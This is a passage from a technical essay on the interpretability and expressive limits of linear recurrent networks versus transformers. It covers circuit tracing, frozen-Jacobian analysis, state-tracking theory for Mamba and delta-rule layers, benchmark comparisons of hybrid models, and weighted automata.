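Freezing attention doesn't make a full transformer linear, because the feed-forward layers are nonlinear too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces these layers with a trained substitute that resembles a sparse autoencoder, but learns to predict the layers' output from their input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each item in the substitute's dictionary, called a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

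The largest substitutes had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the substitute in place, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. (The group used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't raise the figure.)

The substitute is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the group therefore adds the substitute's errors back in as constants and freezes the attention weights and the normalisation layers' divisors. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly, and only the features' thresholds remain nonlinear.

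One feature's effect on another is then its activation times a fixed weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3 to a later feature's input. If other sources add 0.5, the total is 3.5, and the later feature becomes active if its threshold is 2.5. Halving the first activation lowers the total to 2, and the later feature switches off.

The group draws these effects as a graph from the prompt to the answer and removes the weakest parts. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model's answer "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature that promotes "DAG".

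The error terms guarantee that the output matches, so the match is no evidence that the graph describes the model's mechanism. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error terms that nobody can interpret. The group also changed internal values in the original model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Changing individual features gave more encouraging results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first.

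The graphs also don't show why attention went where it did. For the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show the role of "Aunt". When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "(B)", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are "essentially useless" in such cases, and they call the "Aunt Sally" case a kind of regression from the earlier work on small models.

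The gap is hard to close because attention scores depend on pairs of features. With about a hundred active features per position, each pair of positions has about 10,000 feature pairs to consider for every head. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that explains attention patterns through these interactions and adds them to the graphs. The omission therefore seems to be a limit of the first version rather than of freezing in general, although the softmax still makes every weight depend on all the scores.

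### An exact matrix for one sentence

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, avoids the substitute by freezing part of each feed-forward layer too. In many recent models, these layers multiply a linear function of the input by a nonlinear one. Golden treats the nonlinear factor as a constant, along with the attention weights and the normalisation factors. Many open models also add no constant vectors in their linear layers, so the final vector before the readout becomes

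y = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + … + J_T x_T

with one matrix J_i for each token's embedding x_i. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. The sum reproduced the model's own output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision. Golden reports similar results for several model families and applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

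A few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. For each direction, Golden listed the tokens with the most similar embeddings. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which an 8-billion-parameter Llama continues with "Golden", the lists for the later layers include "bridge", "Oakland" and "highway". The lists for the early layers are unintelligible, and even the later ones contain fragments such as "SqlServer". It is easy to find words in the lists that fit the sentence, but less clear what the other entries mean.

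The small error confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that these are the right matrices to study, because infinitely many matrices turn a given vector into a given output. If a layer multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, freezing either one still gives exactly 6 but credits the whole product to the other.

Golden also points out that the matrices change drastically a short distance away from the input. The same thing happens on a small scale when a layer multiplies a number by itself. If we freeze one factor at 3, an input of 4 gives 12 instead of 16. A linear approximation using the ordinary derivative at 3 gives 15.

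Some information in the matrices does carry over to other texts. Golden computed a matrix from an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed the matrix's output into the same layer on new prompts. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge. Another, asked about Arizona, invented a Grand Canyon trail named after the bridge. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

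### What has to stay constant

Although these models are all called "linear", their matrices apply much more broadly in some than in others. The table compares the models by what an analyst has to hold constant.

| What the analyst treats as linear | What has to stay constant | Where the matrices are valid |
|---|---|---|
| ISAN, up to the softmax | Nothing | Every text |
| One Mamba recurrence, acting on its state | The inputs that determine the step sizes and the vectors b and C | Any starting state or edit to the state |
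| One attention head, acting on its values | The attention weights | Any change to the values that leaves queries and keys alone |
| Whole Mamba model | Step sizes, b and C, activations, gates and normalisation factors | One text |
| Whole transformer, Golden's method | Attention weights, feed-forward factors and normalisation factors | One text |
| Whole transformer, circuit tracing | Attention weights, normalisation factors and error terms | One prompt, until a feature crosses its threshold |

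The ISAN is clearly better here. Its matrix for "reve" is the same after "annual" as after any other word, so an analyst can predict what the network will do with a new text. For a full transformer or Mamba, the frozen matrices describe only one run, so the analyst has to recompute them for each new text.

Mamba has less of an advantage over the transformer. Within one layer, its state updates are exactly linear without freezing the state, but an attention head is just as linear in its values. In both models, a change makes the layers above recompute their own gates or weights. Mamba does need fewer constants for long texts. An attention head has a weight for every pair of positions, about half a million for 1,000 tokens, while the number of step sizes and vectors in Mamba grows only in proportion to the length.

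Both also have parameters that stay the same for all texts. In an attention-only transformer with one layer, the two tables describe the model on every input, although a string cannot be collapsed into a single matrix, as it can with an ISAN. Feed-forward layers and greater depth make this description much harder to extend to ordinary language models.

### How the two families look things up

Arithmetic alone can't show whether transformers and recurrent models learn the same methods. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues tested this by changing values inside trained models. Their main task was to look up a key in a list. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", for example, the model reads "C" and has to answer "3". They trained small two-layer models on lists of 32 pairs, with 8,192 possible keys and values in total.

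In the test, they replaced the relevant key in the list, so the model could no longer find the answer. Then they restored the original internal vector at a single position between the two layers. If restoring it at the value repaired the answer, the first layer must have copied the key onto its value, as in induction. If restoring it at the final query repaired the answer, the first layer had already looked it up. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the largest models.

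| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, uses the same two steps as the transformer, while Mamba and DeltaNet do the lookup in one layer. The evidence for this difference is strong because each repair is almost complete at one position and almost absent at the other.

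The group then found that Mamba failed to learn the task without its short convolution, or with one that covers only the current token. In nine of the ten trained versions that performed reasonably well, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the position of the next key. In the example, information about "C" ends up at "F", where the recurrence can use it. A token-to-token matrix of the recurrence alone would then connect the answer to "F", which is unrelated to the question.

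Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does use induction, inside a single layer. This conclusion depends on defining induction broadly, as associating a key with its value and then retrieving that value. Whether or not this counts as induction, Mamba does it with different parts from those a transformer uses.

The architecture doesn't fully determine the method, either. A second task used strings generated from a grammar with a tree structure, so the distance between related tokens could vary. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution, reaching 93.4%, and in that case it used two layers much as a transformer does.

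The group acknowledges that the models were tiny and the tasks artificial. Training also seems to have had a large effect on some results. DeltaNet reached 85.3% with vectors of 64 numbers but only 55.5% with 128, although larger vectors should make the task easier. The comparison therefore shows which methods these models learned, but not which ones large language models of each type use.

### Transformer tools on recurrent models

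The experiments by Arora's group required only internal vectors that a researcher can replace, and didn't rely on linearity. The same is true of much other work on recurrent models, which mostly borrows tools from transformers. For example, researchers adapted attention rollout, relevance propagation and sparse autoencoders to Mamba. This is partly because the tools already existed for transformers, but it also suggests that linear recurrence has so far added fairly little to what analysts do in practice.

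Borrowing tools works best if both families of models represent text in similar ways. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, claim that they do. They applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layers of Mamba, with 130 million parameters, and Pythia, a transformer with 70 million, and recorded where each feature fired in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They then matched each of Mamba's 12,288 features with the most similar of Pythia's 32,768, measuring similarity as the number of tokens where both features fired divided by the number where at least one did.

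By this measure, 99.98% of Mamba's features were "aligned" with a Pythia feature. But that only required a similarity above 0.35, and the best match in the study was 0.41. If two features fire equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means about half of each feature's firings coincide with the other's.

Nagaraj and colleagues also had no baseline for chance similarity, which depends heavily on how often features fire. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of tokens would have an expected similarity of 0.35. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds from the observed range and that Pythia's larger dictionary may have inflated the matches. Their result is compatible with similar concepts in both models, but it's too weak to support their conclusion that transformer methods probably transfer to state space models "with high fidelity".

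Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used borrowed tools to change Mamba's behaviour. They computed the model's hidden attention, averaged it into one weight per token, and used these weights to combine a layer's states into a single vector. From 768 components of such vectors, they selected those that varied most across texts and whose removal harmed predictions. They then multiplied these components by 5 or 2 while the model ran.

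They chose the layer and the factors using general text and did not adjust them for particular tasks. Performance improved by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks. The 130-million-parameter Mamba model's score for finding a fact in a long text rose from 84% to 92%.

The improvement is useful if it holds up, but the explanation is doubtful. Mohan and colleagues describe a bottleneck in which a few components carry most of the information, yet they selected 668 of the 768 components, or 87%. To show that the selection matters, they would need to compare it with amplifying all the components or a random 668.

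They also report that disturbing these components in Mamba raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 394.1% on factual questions, while a transformer remained fairly stable. That figure matches only one of the nine types of fact they list, the original network of a television programme, and the average increase over all nine is about 198%. In the transformer, the corresponding change improved predictions for seven of the nine types, which suggests that it didn't remove the parts that store those facts. The comparison therefore can't show that Mamba concentrates its knowledge more than a transformer does.

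## What linearity costs in capability

Matrix analysis is of little use if the models it applies to are too weak to matter. Theorists study what a linear recurrence can represent, usually on small state-tracking problems, where the network must know the exact state of a system after a long list of changes. Developers measure how well large models predict text, answer questions and find facts. A model can fail at exact state tracking and still predict ordinary text well, so a proof that a layer can't do some task isn't enough to judge how useful the layer is.

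### Parity and counting modulo 3

The parity task asks whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. A state of one number is enough. It starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 at each 1 and leaves it alone at each 0. On "1 0 1 1" the state goes −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final minus sign means that the count is odd. (The earlier update h → 1 − h is the same flip, made around 0.5 instead of 0.)

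A Mamba layer can't make this flip, because its factors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the layer halves the state at each 1 and then adds 1. Over a run of 1s, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and on towards 2, with each step half as large as the last. After 20 steps, the next 1 changes the state by only about a millionth, and soon rounding makes the states for odd and even counts identical. With a factor of exactly 1, the state grows instead, and the readout has to distinguish odd from even in ever larger numbers. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that a diagonal layer with no negative factors and a fixed number of digits per number can't track parity on strings of arbitrary length.

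The factor also has to depend on the input. If the network multiplied by −1 at every step, the sign would depend on the length of the string rather than the number of 1s. S4's fixed matrix therefore fails at parity too, even though its eigenvalues can be negative or complex.

Counting modulo 3 needs a state that returns to its starting point after three steps. A flip returns after two, so it can't count modulo 3, but a rotation by 120 degrees can. On a state of two numbers, the rotation's matrix has the rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5). It takes (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.87), then to (−0.5, −0.87), then back to (1, 0). The same rotation can be written as multiplying a single complex number by e^(2πi/3). In general, multiplying by e^(2πi/k) counts modulo k, and k = 2 gives the −1 used in the parity task. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, which this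 rotation has.

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, trained single layers on strings of up to 60 symbols, then found the longest strings, up to 1,000 symbols, on which accuracy stayed above 90%. Mamba failed at parity. A version of Mamba with factors between −1 and 1 passed the parity test at length 1,000 but failed to count modulo 6. A layer with complex factors counted modulo 6 up to length 940. These results match the theory closely.

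### Why a fixed matrix has trouble with subtraction

Fan, Chi and Rudnicky (2023), in *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a short argument about subtraction. Let A be the fixed matrix, z the starting state, and u₀, u₁ and u₋ the vectors that the network adds for "0", "1" and "−". The two expressions "0−1" and "1−0" lead to these states:

0−1: A³z + A²u₀ + Au₋ + u₁

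1−0: A³z + A²u₁ + Au₋ + u₀

The expressions "0−1" and "1−0" equal −1 and 1, so their states must differ. The difference between the states is (A² − I)(u₀ − u₁), which doesn't depend on the starting state. Putting "0−" in front of both expressions gives "0−0−1" and "0−1−0", which both equal −1, so Fan and his co-authors require their states to be equal. But the extra characters change only the starting state, so the difference is still (A² − I)(u₀ − u₁). It would have to be nonzero for the first pair and zero for the second, which is impossible.

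A minus sign in front of a digit should change what the digit contributes, but a fixed matrix gives the last three characters the same effect regardless of what came before them. The fixed-matrix network from Foerster's group had the same weakness on Wikipedia text.

The proof assumes that equal answers need equal states. A nonlinear readout could map two different states to −1, so the proof doesn't rule out every network with a fixed matrix. The experiments are more persuasive. Fan and colleagues trained networks on strings of about 40 characters and tested them on strings of about 500. On the sum of a string of digits modulo 5, where guessing gives 20%, S4 scored 27%. A network that computed its matrix from the input, in 8-by-8 blocks, scored 100%. On a task that mixes addition, subtraction and multiplication, S4 again scored 27% and the other network 100%. All the networks were almost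 perfect at the training length, so only the longer strings showed which had learned the rule.

### Diagonal matrices and the order of events

Many changes give different results when applied in a different order. A short program might set x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2, then swap x with y, y with z, and x with y again. The values go from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). If the program swaps y with z first and then x with y, the values after two swaps are (2, 0, 1) instead of (1, 2, 0).

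Diagonal matrices give the same product in either order, but the layer also adds a vector at each step, and the state depends on the order of those additions, so the layer might still track swaps. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the additions don't help when numbers have finitely many digits. Coordinates that shrink, grow or drift are useless in the long run, as the parity example suggests, which leaves only rotations around some centre. Suppose two tokens rotate the same coordinate around different centres, for example by half turns around 0 and around 1. The first takes h to −h and the second takes h to 2 − h, so reading both in that order takes h to h + 2, and repeating the pair increases h without limit. All tokens must therefore rotate a coordinate around the same centre, and such rotations give the same result in any order.

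A single diagonal layer with complex factors can therefore track a set of reversible changes (a group) only if their order makes no difference. Two layers can also track shuffles of three objects. Any such shuffle consists of a swap or no swap, followed by zero, one or two turns that move every object one place round. The first layer stores 1 if the number of swaps so far is even and −1 if it is odd. A swap mirrors the arrangement, so a clockwise turn after it has the same effect as an anticlockwise turn before it. The second layer therefore rotates its state by 120 degrees for each turn, forwards or backwards depending on the first layer's sign. Together, the two states identify the arrangement.

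With k layers, diagonal models can track exactly those groups that break down into k nested pieces in each of which order makes no difference. Groups that break down like this in some finite number of steps are solvable. Shuffles of three or four objects are solvable and shuffles of five are not, so no number of diagonal layers can track five objects through every possible list of shuffles. (In the experiments, even the two-layer models failed to learn shuffles of three.)

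Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, had reached a similar limit using circuit theory, which also covers transformers. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. A gate in these circuits may check whether at least k of its inputs are 1. Such a circuit can do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in succession. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically with the input's length, but each gate takes only two inputs.

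Tracking five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it, they could do everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists think they can't, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues show that models with fixed matrices, diagonal matrices or matrices that are all diagonal in one shared basis can solve only problems in TC⁰, as is true of transformers. If the conjecture is right, none of these models can track five objects over sequences of every length with a fixed number of layers. The same limit applies to following a chess game when the notation gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches.

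Merrill's group also proves that one linear layer can do any task that a machine with finitely many states can do, provided that each token selects its own unrestricted matrix, so linearity does not cause this limit. The state vector has one slot per state of the machine, with a 1 in the current state's slot and zeros elsewhere, and each token's matrix moves the 1 to the slot for the next state. An ISAN can hold exactly these matrices. To track shuffles of five objects, it could use just five slots containing the objects' labels and one permutation matrix per shuffle. The ISAN, the most transparent design in this field, is therefore more capable at state tracking than Mamba, at least in theory.

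### Building rotations from reflections

Delta-rule layers use matrices that fall between diagonal and unrestricted ones. Apart from its forget gate, such a layer multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, which has eigenvalue 1 − β in the direction of the key k and 1 in every perpendicular direction. In the standard version β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Grazzi and his co-authors extend this range to between 0 and 2, which allows negative eigenvalues. At β = 2 the matrix is a Householder reflection, which reverses the state's component along k and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged.

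A reflection can swap two coordinates. With k = (0.71, −0.71), the matrix kkᵀ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so I − 2kkᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This is the swap from the toy model with tokens a and b. One layer with the doubled range can therefore track any shuffling in which each token swaps at most two objects.

Moving three objects round in a circle takes two swaps, so one reflection per token isn't enough. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) makes several delta-rule updates for each token, each with its own key, value and strength. With n updates, the transition matrix is a product of n reflections (or of weaker versions, where β is below 2), and one layer can handle tokens that move up to n + 1 objects. Five objects, for example, need four updates. Reflecting a point in two lines that meet at 60 degrees rotates it by 120 degrees, so a layer with two updates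 per token can also count modulo 3 without complex numbers.

The computation grows in proportion to n, the number of updates per token, because the layer in effect reads a sequence n times as long. No factor lengthens a vector, so the state stays stable however many factors the layer multiplies. Siems and colleagues found that one layer with two updates per token learned shuffles of three objects and kept working beyond the training length of 128. With one update per token, they needed three layers, although they prove two can suffice.

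### Four levels of state tracking

Shuffling five objects is an extreme test of state tracking, and most text may require much less. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels. Each level in the table includes the ones above it, and the last column gives a type of model that can provably handle the whole level.

| Level | Typical program statement | Sufficient model |
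|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | let x = 4 | Softmax attention with fixed precision |
| Overwrite (aperiodic) | x = 4, later x = 2 | Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 |
| Update from the old value (soluble) | x = x + 5, wrapping round at a maximum | Idealised attention with growing precision |
| Swap variables (general finite) | x, y = y, x | Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 |

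The idealised attention in the third row gives equal weight to all positions that best match the query, and its numerical precision increases with the length of the text. Softmax attention with extra precision only when summing values can't handle all of the second level.

The theorem that a layer without negative eigenvalues can't track parity assumes exact arithmetic. The hierarchy paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet layer that has no negative eigenvalues but uses rounding to detect whether a run of a's has even length. An analyst who multiplied this layer's matrices exactly would miss the method. Nobody has shown that trained models use rounding this way, but the construction is a reason to be careful with proofs and interpretations that treat a network's numbers as exact.

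The same paper tests models on StateBench, where a model must work out the final values of some variables from their starting values and a list of up to 64,000 assignments. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate at every tested length on the first three levels, with or without negative eigenvalues. On swaps, the version with negative eigenvalues kept working up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them got worse as soon as problems exceeded the training length. The transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

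General-purpose models did much worse. Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and a hybrid version that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet both reached about 90% on overwriting. On swaps, every open model in the test performed at chance, including the hybrid, whose recurrent layers have the negative eigenvalues that the theory requires. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 handled the first two levels well. On the other two, they fell to chance once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

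How much this matters depends on what people use the models for. For the short Python programs in CruxEval, the paper counts the steps at which changing a variable could affect the result. Many programs scored very low, like the overwriting problems, and many others scored very high, like the updates and swaps. Understanding code therefore requires exact tracking, though these programs are far shorter than the problems on which the best models failed.

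### What an analyst gives up for each gain

| Transition matrix | What one layer can track | How an analyst combines many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Not even parity | Raise each eigenvalue to a power |
| Diagonal, factors from 0 to 1 | A value until a later token replaces it | Multiply the factors in each coordinate |
| Diagonal, complex factors | Also reversible changes whose order makes no difference | Multiply sizes and add angles in each coordinate |
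| One reflection per token | Exchanges of two objects | Multiply matrices that share no basis, each defined by one key |
| n reflections per token | Shuffles that move up to n + 1 objects | The same, with n keys per token |
| Dense, chosen by the input | Anything with finitely many states | Multiply general matrices |

Layers further down the table compute more and are harder to read. For a state of 128 numbers, a diagonal matrix has 128 entries to inspect and a dense one has 16,384. A dense matrix also mixes the coordinates, so a reader can no longer follow the effect of one separately from the others. Dense matrices are also slow. The network from Fan's group took 0.03 seconds to process 500 symbols in parallel with 8-by-8 blocks, and 0.0008 seconds with 1-by-1 blocks, which make the matrix diagonal.

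The trade-off is less strict than it appears in the table. A permutation matrix is easy to read even though it is not diagonal, and one layer with three coordinates tracks three objects in an obvious way. The diagonal solution needs two layers, and the state of the first determines which way the second rotates. Each matrix is simpler, but part of the algorithm is now in the nonlinear connection between the layers. An analyst who looked only at the diagonal factors would see 120-degree rotations and still have to work out why some go backwards.

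Dense matrices are also easier to study when they come from a fixed list, as in the ISAN, than when a layer computes a new one for every token.

### Language models with linear recurrent layers

On ordinary language tasks, linear recurrent layers compare much better with attention than one might expect from the theory. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and designed Gated DeltaNet-2, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Their hybrids alternate recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 2,000 or so tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns show average accuracy in per cent.

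| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Common-sense tasks | Finding facts in a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.22 | 50.86 | 38.07 |
| Mamba-2 | 16.79 | 51.82 | 26.84 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.40 | 52.07 | 28.09 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.90 | 53.11 | 29.88 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 17.46 | 51.99 | 39.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 16.00 | 52.25 | 39.11 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 hybrid | 15.62 | 53.97 | 42.28 |

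The purely recurrent models predict text better than the transformer but are much worse at finding facts in a passage. On FDA, one of the extraction tasks, the transformer scored 54.78% and the best purely recurrent model 19.98%. This is probably because a recurrent layer has to fit the whole passage into its fixed-size state before the question appears. This weakness is the main practical reason for keeping some attention layers. Linearity isn't the cause, because an LSTM is nonlinear and its state has a fixed size too.

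The passages in the last column were no longer than the hybrids' attention window, so these scores don't show how well hybrids perform on longer texts. On a simple test of finding one item in about 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 97.8% by itself but only 27.4% as a hybrid. The hybrid scored 55.2% at 4,000 tokens. Its 2,000-token window covers half of the shorter text and a quarter of the longer one, so it seems to have found the item mainly when the item was inside the window. The transformer also seems a rather weak baseline, since it found the item only 51.2% of the time at 4,000 tokens, about the length it was trained on.

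Cerruti and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, ran a comparison in which they had less reason to favor any one design, although one of them co-wrote the paper that introduced DeltaNet. Their models had about 350 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens. With the better of two training methods, the transformer reached a loss of 2.349. Gated DeltaNet was worse by itself, at 2.397, but better as a hybrid, at 2.321. Kimi Delta Attention beat the transformer both by itself, at 2.290, and as a hybrid, at 2.273. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

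They also timed training. On sequences of 32,000 tokens, one step took 3.37 seconds for the transformer, 1.56 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 0.96 for the purely recurrent version. Kimi Delta Attention achieved low loss but trained more slowly than the transformer in the main experiments, which used sequences of 4,096 tokens.

Several larger models, including Qwen3.5 and the Olmo 3 hybrid, combine recurrent and attention layers. Hatamizadeh's group also trained hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active per token, and a few layers of attention over the whole text. Changing only the recurrent layers from Mamba-2 to Gated DeltaNet-2 raised the average over knowledge, code, mathematics and common-sense tests from 60.14 to 62.67. The choice of recurrence therefore still matters when attention is available, but the comparison included no attention-only model, so it doesn't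 show whether the hybrids beat a transformer of that size.

Negative eigenvalues made no visible difference to language performance. When Hatamizadeh and his co-authors doubled the range of the erase gate in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 15.90 to 15.95 and the common-sense average fell from 53.11 to 53.04. Grazzi's group had reported gains on real-world tasks as well as on parity, so the question remains open. Removing the delta rule's correction, by contrast, lowered accuracy on one retrieval test from 89.8% to 72.1%, while perplexity rose only to 16.28. At this scale, the model seems to benefit far more from being able to replace a stored item than from being able to flip a sign.

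These scores are stronger evidence that analysts should study practical models than that designers should build in transparency. They show that removing the nonlinear function from the state update reduces language performance only slightly. They don't settle whether a network can also do without the nonlinear layers between its recurrences. The ISAN's results on that point are not encouraging, since it fell well behind an LSTM on the Billion Word Benchmark.

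### What a nonlinear recurrence could still add

In theory, a nonlinear state update adds nothing to the finite-state problems that one layer can solve. Merrill's group proves that a network with a step function in its recurrence can solve all of them, and so can their linear layer with dense matrices. But a nonlinear update may be more robust to small errors in the learned weights. If training produces a rotation of 119 degrees instead of 120, the error grows by one degree with every count, and after 60 counts the state is halfway between two correct positions. A linear update can't correct this, because it either preserves the error or shrinks it together with the information. A nonlinear update can have three resting points and pull the state back to the nearest one, as the tanh network did with two.

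*M²RNN* (2026) brings back nonlinear recurrence for large language models. The model keeps a matrix state, as delta-rule layers do, and updates it with a forget gate and outer products, but it also applies a nonlinear function at each step. The paper reports strong state tracking. It also reports that hybrids of M²RNN and attention significantly outperform equivalent Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet hybrids at predicting text, retrieving facts and handling texts longer than those in training.

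Nonlinear layers are slower because processors can't combine separate stretches of the text in advance, as they can with linear updates. The difference is large enough that the paper recommends using only a few nonlinear layers in a model, and it reports that a few are enough to improve on hybrids without any. If others confirm this, an analyst of such a model could still use matrix products for most of its recurrent layers, but the model might do its exact state tracking in the few nonlinear ones.

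## Whether the learned algorithm can be read off the matrices

Even if a linear network can do a task, an analyst still has to work out how it does it. Foerster's group managed this for bracket counting, and automata theory gives some reason to expect more such successes. Experiments on shuffling tasks show what can go wrong when the matrices are learned.

### One machine in two bases

A finite automaton is an idealised machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each symbol it reads moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A weighted automaton replaces the current state with a vector of numbers. It has a starting vector, one matrix per symbol and a readout. To process a string, it starts with that vector, applies the matrix for each symbol in order, and then applies the readout to the final vector to produce the output.

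Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that these automata are equivalent to linear recurrent networks in which each symbol selects a transition matrix. A network with n hidden units corresponds to an automaton with n states. Without its softmax, the Text8 ISAN is therefore a weighted automaton with 217 states, one for each of its 216 hidden units and one for the constant terms.

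For example, a machine might read a's and b's and output 1 if the number of a's since the last b is odd, and 0 otherwise. It needs two states, even and odd. In the first version below, (1, 0) stands for even and (0, 1) for odd. The second version is the same machine after a change of basis.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | (3, −5) |
| Rows of the matrix for a | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (13, 8) and (−21, −13) |
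| Rows of the matrix for b | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (21, 12) and (−35, −20) |
| Readout | (0, 1) | (5, 3) |

On "a b a", the state in the first version goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), back to (1, 0), and then to (0, 1) again. In the second, it goes from (3, −5) to (−1, 2), back to (3, −5), and then to (−1, 2) again. Both versions finally output 1, which the second computes as 5 × (−1) + 3 × 2. It is easy to see in the first version that "a" swaps the two states and "b" resets the machine to even, but hard to see this in the second. Nothing in training favors the first version.

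The matrices are related in the same way in both versions, though. Multiplying the matrix for a by itself gives the identity, so two a's in a row cancel. Applying the matrix for b after the matrix for a gives the matrix for b again, so a b cancels the effect of an a just before it. An analyst can learn most of how the machine works by checking these products, without finding the better basis.

A weighted automaton is minimal if no smaller one gives the same output for every string. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) collects the main theorems about such automata. One of them, which goes back to Schützenberger in 1961, is that two minimal automata give the same outputs if and only if a change of basis turns one into the other. (Jaeger's theorem about his models of random sequences is closely related.) So if a linear network has no superfluous dimensions,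 its outputs on all strings determine its matrices up to a change of basis.

An analyst can also shrink an automaton that isn't minimal by first removing the directions that the state can never reach, and then those that can never affect an output. A similar procedure checks whether two automata are equivalent. If they aren't, some string shorter than their combined number of states gives different outputs. So if two networks the size of the Text8 ISAN differ on any string, they differ on one of at most 433 characters.

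An analyst can even compute the matrices of a minimal network from its outputs, so the matrices contain no information that its outputs on all strings lack. The matrices have the advantage that an analyst can write them down, while the list of strings is infinite. Rabusseau and colleagues compute matrices from outputs to train linear networks. They estimate a table of outputs with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending, then factor the table into matrices. They tested the method only on toy problems.

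These theorems are of limited help with trained networks because they assume exact numbers, and training leaves small random values almost everywhere in the matrices. Practically every direction is then reachable and has some effect on the output. A 112-dimensional network that needs only five dimensions would therefore count as minimal, unless the analyst decides which values are small enough to ignore.

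The theorems also concern exact outputs, whereas most tasks only require the right answer to score highest. A plain counter can solve the bracket task in this sense if its readout gives depth d a score of dc − d²/2 when the count is c. At a count of 2, for example, depths 1, 2 and 3 score 1.5, 2 and 1.5. A delay line also picks the right depth but gives different scores, so no change of basis connects the two machines.

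With a nonlinear recurrence, an analyst usually has to approximate. Several methods, listed in a talk by Weiss (2021), group nearby hidden states and treat each group as one state of an automaton.

### An exact solution under an added vector

A layer may be able to represent the right machine without training ever finding it. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, studied this problem in a single recurrent layer with a state of 112 numbers:

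h_t = R_n … R_2 R_1 h_(t−1) + b_t

Each R is a full reflection, I − 2uuᵀ, as in DeltaProduct with β = 2. The direction u depends on the token, and the layer adds a vector b_t for each token. A linear readout gives the answer after every step.

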